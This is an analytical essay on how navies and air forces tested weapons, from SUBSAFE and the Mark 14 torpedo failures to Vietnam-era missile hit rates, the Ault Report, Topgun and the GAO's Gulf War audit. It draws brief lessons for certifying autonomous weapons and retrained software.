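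*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this type. During its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the inspections did not delay the ship. Of those, 14% were substandard, which implies more than 400 in the whole submarine. The Navy therefore had evidence of the danger, but had put the schedule ahead of the testing. A volunteer research team, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2021, adds that the Navy had nearly doubled its submarines' operating depth but had not tightened its specifications and quality checks fast enough.

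SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. The Navy marks these parts on diagrams as the certification boundary. Anyone who works inside the boundary must leave what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed weld record or the result of a pressure test. The Navy cannot certify a part without that evidence, however good the work was. Later repairs reopen the certification of any part they touch, and the people who authorize, perform and check each repair must all sign for it.

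Three separate offices take part in the final decision. A technical authority sets the standards and rules on exceptions, a program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and a safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop the certification until the others have resolved its objection. Auditors inspect each submarine before its sea trials, and they also inspect shipyards, engineering offices and the Navy's own headquarters. Many designers and senior managers routinely join the sea trials. Once a year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

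Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The difference is too large to be chance, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it, because submarine design and training also changed over those decades. Sullivan was also describing a program whose technical standards he oversaw, but an outside comparison by NASA (2002) identified similar strengths, including few exceptions to the rules and compliance checks independent of program managers.

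Compliance within the program itself began to slip. In the mid-1980s the Navy set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies inside the boundary. A senior review then found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy corrected these problems without losing a certified submarine. This episode may be better evidence for independent audits than the loss figures, because an audit found the decline before an accident revealed it.

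This discipline doesn't necessarily extend to other dangers. In 2001 the submarine *Greeneville* struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing. According to the anesthesia safety foundation APSF (2003), which looks to other fields for lessons, two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions did not do so. The first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* also cautions that the original carrier studies covered only parts of larger organizations, and that these parts may not represent the whole. Giving an entire navy a single score for safety culture would therefore be a mistake.

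### Which parts suit software that changes?

The separation of authority should transfer most easily, because it doesn't depend on the technology. An office that can stop a submarine's certification could also stop a software update, if it had people who understood the software. Audits of the developer's organization would transfer too. They may matter more for software than for hulls, since a developer might issue hundreds of versions, too many for auditors to examine each in depth.

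Drawing a certification boundary is harder for an autonomous weapon than for a submarine. An engineer can identify the pipes that keep seawater out of a submarine, but any parameter in a neural network may influence the decision to fire. The boundary would have to enclose the whole network, its training data and the sensors that feed it. By SUBSAFE's logic, every retraining would then reopen the certification of everything inside the boundary.

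Documents are also less useful as evidence for a trained system. An inspector can learn a good deal about a weld from a sound record of it, but a complete training log shows only that the developer followed the plan. A record of how each version behaved in trials is a better equivalent to the weld record. MIT's guidance on safety management warns against focusing on paperwork and advises assessors to look for evidence that a design is *not* safe, much as a good opponent does in an operational test.

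Faults in the joints occurred independently, so a sample of 145 could indicate how many of the 3,000 were bad. But copies of the same software share every fault, so inspecting 145 identical drones would reveal no more about their programming than inspecting one. For the same reason, adding a second drone that runs the same program does not protect against the first one's mistakes.

SUBSAFE also schedules inspections for parts that nobody has worked on, because metal degrades with age and use. Unchanged software would need periodic retests too, but the interval is hard to choose. Seawater corrodes a hull at a fairly predictable rate, while an enemy may find a way to fool a sensor at any time.

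SUBSAFE at least begins with the design. Ding argues that many military software accidents begin long before operators make mistakes, when contractors build a system and consult its users too late to change it.

### Five features to look for in advance

The following checklist combines these authors' work with the theories of military innovation, though none of the authors proposes it. It should help analysts make predictions about a service or community before they know how it treated a particular weapon.

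| Feature | Effect on testing | Effect on constraint | Record that would show it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Raises it | Raises it if the testers can block fielding | Charters showing who signs approvals and who writes the testers' performance reports |
| Users who bear the cost of failure | Raises it | Cuts both ways | Deployment plans showing who will be near the weapon |
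| Career stakes in the system | Cuts both ways | Lowers it | Promotion lists and the date when a career path opened |
| Reception of bad news | Raises it if the group welcomes such news | Raises it if the group welcomes such news | Later careers of people who reported faults in older systems |
| Human skill in the group's identity | Cuts both ways | Raises it for machines that would replace the skill | Qualification standards, awards and training hours |

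Having independent testers depends less on culture than the other features do, because a legislature can create a test office that a service never wanted. If this were the only feature that predicted testing, that would suggest civilian oversight explains testing better than culture does.

Users who may die when a weapon fails have a reason to want it tested. Whether they also want it constrained depends on which failure they fear. Troops worried about being hit by their own side's weapon will want tight limits, while a ship's crew facing missiles may want the defensive guns free to fire. Neither group is harmed when a weapon kills foreign civilians. Danger to users therefore predicts more effort on preventing friendly fire than on protecting civilians.

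A new weapon is likely to be tested most rigorously before officers can build careers on it, while its promoters still have to win over skeptics. Once officers' careers depend on the weapon, they have less reason to look for its failures, so testing is likely to weaken. Officers whose careers depend on an older, competing system have the opposite incentive and will favor limits on the new one.

How a unit treats people who report faults is better evidence of how it receives bad news than the number of reports, because a unit with many reports may be dangerous or may be the only one that admits its problems. On the carriers, for example, sailors were not punished for stopping a landing by mistake.

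A group that prides itself on a human skill is likely to ask for a great deal of proof before letting a machine take it over. That pride can also lead the group to block a trial altogether, for fear that the machine will pass. A group whose main skill is operating an automated system has less reason to doubt the automation.

The features can also work against one another. A service that has independent testers but ignores bad news would run many trials and correct few faults, much as the British army did with its tanks. Without independent testers, a service that welcomes bad news would fix what its crews noticed but miss faults that appear only under deliberate attack. Combining the five features into a single score would hide this difference.

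## Why did the US Navy test its carriers but not its torpedoes?

Two groups in the US Navy between the world wars offer a first check on the five features. Naval aviators and the torpedo engineers of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, worked under the same tight budget and prepared for a war with Japan. The aviators tested their aircraft carriers at sea year after year. The engineers' Mark 14 submarine torpedo entered the war with three serious faults, and the Navy needed 21 months of fighting to find and fix them all.

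### Games, deck trials and fleet exercises

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most American battleship construction but let the Navy turn two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Neither entered service until late 1927. Until then the Navy had to work out how to use carriers with only one, *Langley*, a converted coal ship.

Part of this work took place at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers played war games with model fleets. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that these games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's shift from battleships to carriers. The games suggested that aircraft do the most damage when many attack together. A carrier's value therefore depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once, which the players had to take from the rules because a game could not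 measure it.

Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the College, took command of the fleet's carrier aircraft in 1925 and used *Langley* to find out. He crowded more aircraft onto the deck and shortened the time between launches and between landings. Some longer-serving aviators thought this was dangerous, but it worked, and *Langley* went from operating about 14 aircraft to more than 40. According to Naval Gazing (2024), a naval history blog, American crews parked each aircraft at the front of the deck after it landed, behind a crash barrier, and could bring in another every 30 seconds or so, which works out to 40 aircraft in about 20 minutes.

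The Navy then tested these methods against an opponent in the Fleet Problems, large exercises held nearly every year from 1923 to 1940 in which two fleets fought each other without a script. *Last of the Fleet Problems* quotes Reeves as saying in 1929 that the annual cruise put the year's work to "the test of simulated major campaigns". The College used the results to improve the rules for its next games, and Reeves used them to find new problems to solve on deck. Many future admirals studied or taught at the College, so the people who played the games often went on to command the exercises.

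### Fleet Problem IX

In January 1929 a "Black" fleet under Admiral William Pratt tried to disable the Panama Canal while a "Blue" fleet defended it. Each side had one of the big carriers. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, Pratt planned to approach from the direction of the Galápagos Islands, but the exercise budget did not cover enough fuel for all his destroyers to go that way. Reeves proposed sending *Saratoga* at high speed with a single cruiser. At 5:48 a.m. on January 26, *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft 140 miles from the canal. They reached two sets of locks at about seven, and the umpires judged both destroyed. The attackers lost no aircraft to the defenders, though several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

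Time's *Canal Destroyed* put the number of aircraft at 45. It reported that one pilot dropped a weighted letter to his wife beside the locks and that six men drowned during the exercise.

The carriers themselves did badly. The day before the strike, Black battleships had emerged from a squall and opened fire on *Lexington*. The umpires should have ruled her sunk, but they wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her heavily damaged and cut her speed to 18 knots. After *Saratoga* launched her strike, Blue battleships found her in patchy fog and "sank" her. A submarine "sank" her again shortly afterward, but the umpires let her carry on too.

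These rulings favored the carriers, but the danger to them was still clear. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole US Fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and objected to the risks that commanders had taken with the carriers, especially *Saratoga*, to achieve their spectacular success. Pratt thought the result would have justified losing her.

Much of what the exercise revealed did not depend on the umpires. Aircraft really took off in the dark, found their target and ran low on fuel. But the umpires had to judge the damage, because nobody dropped live bombs on the locks. When they ruled that a submarine had sunk *Saratoga*, they assumed that the submarine's torpedoes would run at the right depth and explode.

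### Who commanded the aircraft

Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 to develop and buy the Navy's aircraft. In 1926 it required that a carrier's captain be a qualified naval aviator or aviation observer. Reeves was already a captain when he qualified as an observer. These measures gave aviators a headquarters and a route to senior command, the kind of promotion path that Rosen considers essential to innovation. Aviation knowledge could also matter more than seniority at sea. In Fleet Problem IX, an admiral senior to Reeves was aboard the cruiser that accompanied *Saratoga*, but he let Reeves command because the mission depended on aircraft.

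The Bureau of Aeronautics supplied the aircraft, but admirals who had spent their careers in surface ships judged the exercises, and the aviators had to convince them.

In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft from 1918 until shortly before the Second World War, and historians often blame this for the Royal Navy's loss of its early lead in carriers. British crews usually moved each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one landed, which was safer but slower. The Royal Navy was also more hierarchical than the US Navy, and its staff colleges had less prestige than the American War College, so a junior officer's experiment was less likely to change a senior officer's mind.

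Kuo rejects this interpretation in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020). The British expected to fight near their bases, and they faced land-based enemy aircraft in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East. Kuo argues that these conditions, rather than culture, bureaucratic interests or lack of money, led them to use carriers differently, and that their methods worked for the first couple of years of the war. If so, a small air group is poor evidence that a navy failed to experiment. But Kuo's argument is about how the British used their carriers, and a navy can arrive at a suitable method with or without rigorous trials.

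Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway in June 1942 are a notorious example of failing to test a plan. In the usual story, an umpire rolled dice for an American air attack and ruled that nine hits had sunk two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, directing the games, reduced the hits to three and the losses to one carrier, which then reappeared in the next phase. A month later Japan lost all four carriers of its striking force.

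The story comes from a postwar book by the airman Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, the umpire in the story. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed that Fuchida's account of the battle itself is unreliable on important points. Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have had a fair reason to doubt nine hits. The American umpires of 1929 had also kept "sunk" carriers in play. Returning a ship to a game lets the players keep learning, but it does harm if the planners then forget that the ship was lost. The dice story alone doesn't show that they forgot.

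### Two live shots in fifteen years

The Naval Torpedo Station, on an island in Newport harbor a mile or two from the War College, designed, built and tested the Navy's torpedoes for the Bureau of Ordnance. In 1923 it gained a monopoly on this work. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, considers the station's insularity the biggest obstacle to a good torpedo.

The station's most ambitious project was the Mark 6 magnetic exploder, designed to set off a torpedo's warhead automatically as it passed beneath a ship. Battleships had extra protection along their sides, but an explosion underneath could break the keel. Work began in June 1922. In May 1926, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the station fired two torpedoes with experimental exploders. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* describes photographs of both shots, which were fired at an old submarine, *L-8*. One torpedo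 passed under the hull without exploding, and the other sank the submarine.

The Navy never repeated the experiment before the war. One success in two shots shows almost nothing about reliability, since an exploder that failed 97% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of working at least once in two attempts. Yet *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, published in 1953, mentions only the successful shot, though it concedes that this success ended realistic trials too early.

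Later tests used exercise heads instead of live warheads. In the early 1930s the cruiser *Indianapolis* fired about a hundred torpedoes with these heads near the equator, where the earth's magnetic field differs from the field at Newport. Pratt, by then the Navy's professional head, offered the Bureau an old destroyer that was due for scrapping as a target. He had been willing to risk a carrier in an exercise, but he forbade the use of a live warhead against the destroyer and wanted the Bureau to pay for raising it if it sank. The Bureau declined.

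The Bureau also kept the exploder secret from the fleet. It issued the Mark 5, which was identical except that it lacked the magnetic feature, and planned to replace it with the real exploder in wartime. Crews routinely fired practice torpedoes underneath their targets to avoid damage, which would have been an ideal way to test a magnetic exploder hundreds of times. Selected officers began training on the real device only in the summer of 1941.

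### Three faults, each hiding the next

The first fault was that the torpedoes ran too deep. The Mark 14 controlled its depth by measuring water pressure through an opening in its tapering tail. Water flowing past the tail at high speed lowered the pressure there, so the mechanism registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head, but the recorder's opening happened to be at a place with almost the same error, so its readings matched the mechanism's and were also wrong. The recorder was accurate in a tank of still water, so calibrating it there did not reveal the error. A developer could make the same mistake today by using one image-recognition program to grade another that was trained on the same mislabeled pictures.

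Exercise heads were also lighter than real warheads, and the difference grew as the Bureau added explosive to the warheads. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which measured depth independently of the depth recorder. When the two measurements differed, the station trusted the recorder.

Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but according to F. J. Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League, the Bureau did not warn submarine commands generally until April 1942. By June, submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, then ordered his own trial with a fishing net at Frenchman's Bay. On June 20 a torpedo set for 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. After two more shots the next day, Lockwood's officers put the average error at 11 feet. The Bureau criticized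 their method but accepted an error of 10 feet on August 1, after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened.

Once crews corrected for depth, the second fault became visible. Many magnetic exploders went off too early. On April 9, 1943, the submarine *Tunny* fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese carriers from close range. The crew heard seven explosions, but intelligence later showed that all seven were premature.

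The exploder sensed changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field around a ship. At high latitudes, where the earth's field is steep, this signal changes most sharply almost directly beneath the keel. Nearer the equator the field is flatter, so the exploder could respond too early or not at all. On June 24, 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic feature.

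That left the ordinary contact exploder, which was supposed to detonate a torpedo when it struck a hull. On July 24, 1943, *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker with its first torpedoes, then fired at the motionless ship from square to its side, the ideal angle. The captain fired 15 torpedoes in all and claimed 12 hits, but only those in the first two salvos exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where experts found nothing wrong with it.

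Starting on August 31, Lockwood, now in Hawaii, had torpedoes fired into a cliff. His staff also used a crane to drop sand-filled warheads 90 feet onto steel plates, and 70% of the exploders failed when they struck squarely. The Bureau's history gives the height as 900 feet, but that must be an error, because an object falling 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed, while one falling 900 feet would land at about 140.

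The firing mechanism was designed for slower torpedoes. Raising the speed from 33.5 to 46.3 knots nearly doubled the forces of a direct hit, which bent the pins that guided the mechanism. Glancing hits damaged it less and set off the warhead more often, so a well-aimed shot was more likely to fail than a poor one. Mechanics at Pearl Harbor made the moving parts lighter, and corrected torpedoes went to sea in September.

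A short series of trials can expose a fault this large, even though it can't prove that a weapon is reliable. If 70% of direct hits were duds, three live shots at a hulk would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one dud. The three torpedoes would have cost about $30,000.

### How the Bureau answered complaints

The Bureau had received warnings in peacetime. In 1938 half of a destroyer group's torpedoes malfunctioned during practice off California, and many surfaced with mud on their noses after hitting the bottom 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. In 1939 Newport itself reported premature explosions, and a visiting physicist found four causes in about a week. He also told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate.

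According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, the Bureau first blamed submarine captains for the wartime failures. This was plausible. Captains using the same torpedoes in the same waters reported very different results. Some hit with more than 60% of their shots, and others with fewer than 10%. A mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The Bureau estimated that 2% of shots exploded prematurely, while captains thought about 10% did.

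The Bureau's figures were poor partly because crews could get into trouble for being honest. Tyrell Jacobs, the captain of *Sargo*, disabled his magnetic exploders on his first war patrol and got into trouble for it. Others disabled theirs secretly and falsified their patrol reports, so the Bureau was unknowingly counting results from altered weapons. A force that punishes people for reporting faults may end up with data that seem to show no fault.

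Submarine force commanders also dismissed their captains' complaints. In August 1942 Lockwood thought correcting the depth had solved the problem, and he was slow to accept that the exploder was defective. Once the Bureau recognized the fault in the contact exploder, it acted promptly, and its own trials against armor plate in Chesapeake Bay confirmed Lockwood's result. William Blandy, who became the Bureau's chief in 1941, wrote in an angry wartime directive that much of the work should have been done years earlier. He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device as standard without first testing it in conditions as close to battle as possible.

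### The two cases and the five features

| Feature | Carriers | Torpedoes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Fleet commanders and umpires judged the aviators' methods | Newport designed, built and tested the weapon |
| Users who bear the cost of failure | Aviators flew in the trials | Submariners had little part in development |
| Career stakes in the system | High, but aviators still had to persuade other admirals | High, and Newport had no competitor |
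| Reception of bad news | Wiley criticized the use of carriers in his official report | Investigators blamed maintenance and crews |
| Human skill in the group's identity | Pilots needed carriers in order to practice their skill | Craftsmen trusted their own methods, and a captain's poor aim could explain any miss |

The first row shows the clearest contrast. Reading too much into the other rows would be risky, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcome.

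The torpedo case shows that danger to users is not enough to make a navy test a weapon. Submariners had more reason than anyone to want a reliable torpedo, but before the war they could not test the exploder because they did not know it existed. Once they had the authority to run trials, they needed only a net, a cliff and a crane.

Rear Admiral Ralph Christie's behavior is more revealing, because he had led the exploder's development at Newport and, in 1943, commanded submarine crews who depended on it. His command was in the South West Pacific, outside Nimitz's authority, and he kept the magnetic feature in use there until at least December, about six months after the Pacific Fleet had given it up. He did not think it worked well, but he feared that the Navy would never return to the idea if his command abandoned it too.

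### Cost, secrecy and rivalry

Money explains part of the difference. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and a live trial destroyed it. The Navy allocated only $143,000 to develop the Mark 14, so ten live shots would have used 70% of it. A carrier exercise consumed fuel and some aircraft, but the ship was available again the next year. Yet ten torpedoes would have cost about 0.03% of the Navy's average annual budget, and money does not explain why the Navy also skipped much cheaper tests, such as dropping a sand-filled warhead from a crane.

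Secrecy accounts for only one of the three faults. The depth mechanism and the contact exploder, in the form of the Mark 5, were in ordinary use throughout the fleet. The Navy also shared other secrets. By 1938 it had told the Army, Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Radio Corporation of America about its radar work, and the Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in three companies to help design secret gunnery computers. Secrecy probably did more harm at Newport because the station was already isolated.

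Rivalry between services is a stronger alternative to the cultural explanation. In the early 1920s the Army airman Billy Mitchell campaigned for a separate air force that would have taken over naval aviation, so the Navy needed to show what its own aircraft could do. No other service wanted to build submarine torpedoes. This explanation fits the prediction that testing is most rigorous where two services compete for a mission, and it does not require aviators and engineers to have held different beliefs.

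Civilians also influenced both outcomes, improving the testing of carriers and worsening the testing of torpedoes. Congress gave aviators their own bureau and the command of carriers, but it supported Newport's monopoly on torpedoes. New England's representatives later resisted reopening a second torpedo factory in Virginia to keep the work in their region.

Torpedo failures were also harder to see than carrier failures. The whole deck crew sees a bad landing, but a torpedo that passes ten feet too deep under a practice target looks like a success. Germany's navy went to war with almost the same faults in depth control, magnetic exploders and contact exploders, and later court-martialed four senior officers over them. That navy had a different government and different traditions, so the shared faults may have arisen because torpedoes are hard to test well. But Japan's navy fired live torpedoes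 at target ships extensively before the war, so realistic trials were possible.

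## What did guided missiles and bombs reveal about tests and combat?

The Mark 14 torpedo's faults emerged in combat because the Navy had hardly tested it beforehand. The missiles that American fighters carried over North Vietnam from 1965 had been tested extensively and still failed most of the time. The Navy and the Air Force both flew the F-4 Phantom against the same enemy, so their reactions to these failures are easier to compare than those of aviators and torpedo engineers.

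### Trials that predicted seven hits in ten

The Phantom carried the Sparrow missile, which homed on radar waves that the fighter bounced off its target, and the Sidewinder, which homed on heat. Early Phantoms had no gun, because the Pentagon expected missiles to decide future air combat at long range. According to Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, operational tests had predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71% of the time and the Sidewinder 65%. Between 1965 and 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8%. The early Sidewinder's success rate was about 15%. These gaps are too large to be explained by hits that failed to bring down an aircraft.

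In almost all the trials, the target was a drone flying straight at high altitude, often with an artificially strengthened radar reflection. Technicians had stored and handled the missiles with unusual care. When a missile failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run trial rather than the design. Excusing failures can greatly raise the reported hit rate. If a missile hits 50 times in 100 shots and testers discard 30 of the misses as invalid, they can report 50 hits in 70 shots, or 71%.

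The missiles' designers had large bombers in mind, but North Vietnam's MiG fighters were small and turned hard at low altitude. American aircraft shot down 118 MiGs in those years and lost 55 of their own in air combat, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. In the last year of the Korean War, the Air Force's ratio had been almost 14 to 1.

### The Ault Report

In July 1968 the head of the Navy, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out what was wrong with its missiles. Earlier reviews had each examined one part of the problem, and they kept repeating several recommendations that had no effect. Ault's teams followed the missiles from the factory through depots, carriers and cockpits to the repair shop. A conference of more than 200 people produced a list of about 200 problems. During the review, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrow missiles in combat, and none shot down an aircraft.

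Naval Air Systems Command published the findings in 1969 as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review*, usually called the Ault Report. Its most useful figures give the probability of success at each stage of a Sparrow shot.

| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and aircraft's control system work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
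| Rocket motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot succeeds | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

A shot succeeds only if every stage does, so the last row is the product of the others. For combat, the product is 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 ≈ 0.13.

Most of the drop from 0.57 to 0.13 had already occurred in firings at home, so the Navy could have discovered most of the problem in peacetime by having ordinary squadrons fire ordinary missiles and counting the results.

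The figures also show that better equipment would have helped more than better crew performance. The success rate would have risen from 13% to about 18% if crews had performed as well in combat as they did at home, and to about 27% if the missile and its control system had worked as well as new ones. Most of Ault's recommendations accordingly concerned maintenance, spare parts, contracts and quality control. His team wanted to freeze designs so that engineers could concentrate on reliability, and to delay production of the next Sparrow until it performed satisfactorily.

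Crews had serious trouble judging whether they were within the missile's limits. On an instrumented range in California, experienced fighter pilots took about half of their simulated shots from outside them. The Phantom's computer calculated the limits for a high-flying bomber, so against a MiG the crew had to judge them by eye. Some squadrons had gone to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile. Naval Air Systems Command recommended instrumented ranges on both coasts, at least one live firing a year for every fighter, and an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, California.

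The school, soon known as Topgun, graduated its first class in April 1969. Its instructors flew aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and advised students to rely on the Sidewinder rather than the Sparrow. Pilots of the F-8, an older fighter that still had guns, had kept practicing dogfighting before the war, and Angevine notes that the Navy sent some of them to help Ault with his review.

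The Navy as a whole was less committed. It had closed its previous gunnery school in 1960. Hankins (2018), writing on the myths about Topgun, says the school struggled to get aircraft and most of its instructors expected the Navy to shut it in 1971.

### New equipment for the Air Force

The Air Force had information from combat. In 1966 a Pentagon research office commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside body, to reconstruct air battles in a study called Red Baron. The analysts found that many Air Force crews had never seen the MiG that attacked them from behind. The Air Force concluded that its crews needed better warning and better weapons.

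The Air Force bought a version of the Phantom with a built-in gun. It also replaced the Sidewinder, originally a Navy missile, with its own Falcon, whose coolant ran out two minutes after the pilot armed it. Within three months of the Falcon's arrival, commanders decided to go back to the Sidewinder. New versions of the older missiles helped little. Crews fired 281 "dogfight" Sparrows during the war and scored 34 kills, or 12%. Duddy (2025) concludes in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam* that wartime redesigns made no significant difference to the results.

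The Air Force also kept a four-aircraft formation in which usually only the leader fired, although its own tests early in the war had found its standard tactics ineffective. Many of its officers thought it did so because the main alternative, a pair of aircraft, was so closely associated with the Navy. Rivalry can motivate a service to look for another's faults, but here it also seems to have led the Air Force to reject solutions the Navy had already found.

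There was a reasonable case against riskier training. Surprise attacks accounted for about four-fifths of losses to MiGs, and dogfighting practice does little for a crew that never sees its attacker. Ground fire and surface-to-air missiles were also more dangerous than MiGs. The Air Force had cut its aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965, partly by restricting maneuvers in training. If realistic dogfights had raised accidents by only a tenth, the Air Force would have lost about 26 more aircraft a year, slightly more than the 24 it lost to MiGs in 1972.

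### Reading the exchange ratios

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed on a large scale in 1972. Angevine gives these results for the two periods.

| Service | Before the halt | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 MiGs for 6 losses (from October 1967) | 24 MiGs for 2 losses |
| Air Force | 27 MiGs for 24 losses (October 1967 to March 1968) | 48 MiGs for 24 losses |

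The Navy's kill ratio rose from 1.5:1 to 12:1, which is the usual evidence that Topgun worked. The Air Force's ratio reached 2:1, which was no better than the American average for 1965 to 1968 but nearly double its own ratio in the months before the bombing halt.

The ratio is based on only two losses, so two more would have halved it. *Making a MiG-Killer*, published by From Balloons to Drones, puts the Navy's 1972 ratio at 6 to 1. Even at 6 to 1, the Navy did much better than the Air Force, but training was only one of the differences between them.

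The Navy had a better missile. Its latest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings (46%), while the Air Force's latest version, rushed into service after tightly controlled trials, scored 4 in 31 attempts (13%). The Air Force asked for the Navy's version, but it did not fit Air Force launchers. The Navy also fought nearer the coast, where radar ships could warn its crews about MiGs. Its aviators returned for more combat cruises, while Air Force crews went home after a year or 100 missions. By June 1968 the average Air Force pilot facing MiGs had 240 hours in his type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965.

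Not all of the Navy's successful crews were Topgun graduates. Hankins points out that Randy Cunningham and William Driscoll, the first American aces of the war, had been involved with the school but had not been students there. Topgun also chose its students from the best pilots, who would probably have done better than average anyway.

The Air Force's own recovery in 1972 shows that equipment could improve combat results. In late July it opened a center called Teaball, which combined radar with intercepted enemy radio traffic and told crews where the MiGs were. The Air Force's kill ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1. Of the six aircraft it lost to MiGs after that, at least three went down while Teaball was out of order.

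The best evidence that training mattered comes from the Air Force's own Phantom crews. In interviews after the war, they named training as the most important reason for the Navy's higher exchange ratio, though they had good reason to blame their equipment. Training probably helped, but the exchange ratios cannot show how much. The Navy's Topgun program taught its students which missile to trust, and the Navy scored 23 of its 24 kills with the Sidewinder, so the effects of the missile and the training are hard to separate.

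### Red Flag

In October 1972, at the suggestion of instructors at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the Air Force formed its first "aggressor" squadron there to fly as the enemy in training. In 1975 a group of middle-ranking officers who knew of research showing that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions proposed giving every pilot the equivalent of those missions in Nevada. The first Red Flag exercise began six months after the head of Tactical Air Command approved the idea. Visiting squadrons fought the aggressors over a range whose instruments recorded what happened.

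In 1977 the Air Force and Navy used the same methods to evaluate weapons in joint trials called AIMVAL and ACEVAL. F-14s and F-15s fought small F-5s that stood in for Soviet fighters, while computers tracked the aircraft and scored simulated missile shots. The tracking settled much of the argument over who had been in position to fire. But the scores still depended on assumptions about how well the missiles would fly, much as the umpires of 1929 had assumed that torpedoes would explode.

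Senior officers had been slow to accept criticism of wartime training. Angevine attributes the delay to generals who had run that training and still held high positions. The Air Force did not feel free to criticize it until the late 1970s, as veterans of the air war rose in rank.

*Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, gives hit rates of 51% for the Sparrow and 67% for the Sidewinder in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles, the crews and the enemy had all changed by then, so better trials alone cannot explain the improvement.

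### Bridges as a test of laser-guided bombs

A laser-guided bomb steers toward a laser spot that someone keeps on the target. The Air Force tried early versions in combat in Southeast Asia in 1968 and used them widely in Laos while the bombing of North Vietnam was suspended, so crews had several years of experience before the most important attacks.

The Thanh Hoa railway bridge in North Vietnam was the best-known target. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against it, lost 11 aircraft and never brought it down. Fourteen Phantoms armed mainly with laser-guided bombs broke it on May 13, 1972, and all returned. A few days earlier, similar attacks had put Hanoi's Paul Doumer Bridge out of use.

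A bridge is a good test of a bomb because a photograph taken the next day shows whether the bridge is still standing, whatever the crews believed they had hit. The result is also narrow, because a bridge is large and cannot move, and a laser cannot guide a bomb through thick cloud. The count of 14 Phantoms leaves out the supporting aircraft. A typical strike on North Vietnam that year involved 75 to 110 aircraft, most of which protected the few that carried bombs.

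### Auditing the Gulf War

After the 43-day air campaign against Iraq in 1991, the Pentagon and manufacturers made broad claims for guided weapons. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked them. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) used the military's damage assessments to separate targets that were fully destroyed from those that were not, then compared the aircraft and bombs sent against each group. For the F-117 stealth aircraft, it also compared reported hits with cockpit video and other records.

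The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs hit. GAO put the rate at between 41% and 60%, which it still considered highly effective. The figures differ partly because the two sides counted different things. The Independent reported GAO's finding that F-117s released bombs on only 75% of scheduled attacks. If every claimed hit was real, the chance that a scheduled attack produced one was 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, the top of GAO's range. The rate per bomb dropped is useful to an engineer judging the guidance system, but a commander planning a raid needs the rate per scheduled attack.

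The lower figure reflects doubts about the hits, a third of which the auditors could not corroborate, according to The Spokesman-Review. A missing or unclear video does not prove a miss, so giving a range is more honest than giving either figure alone.

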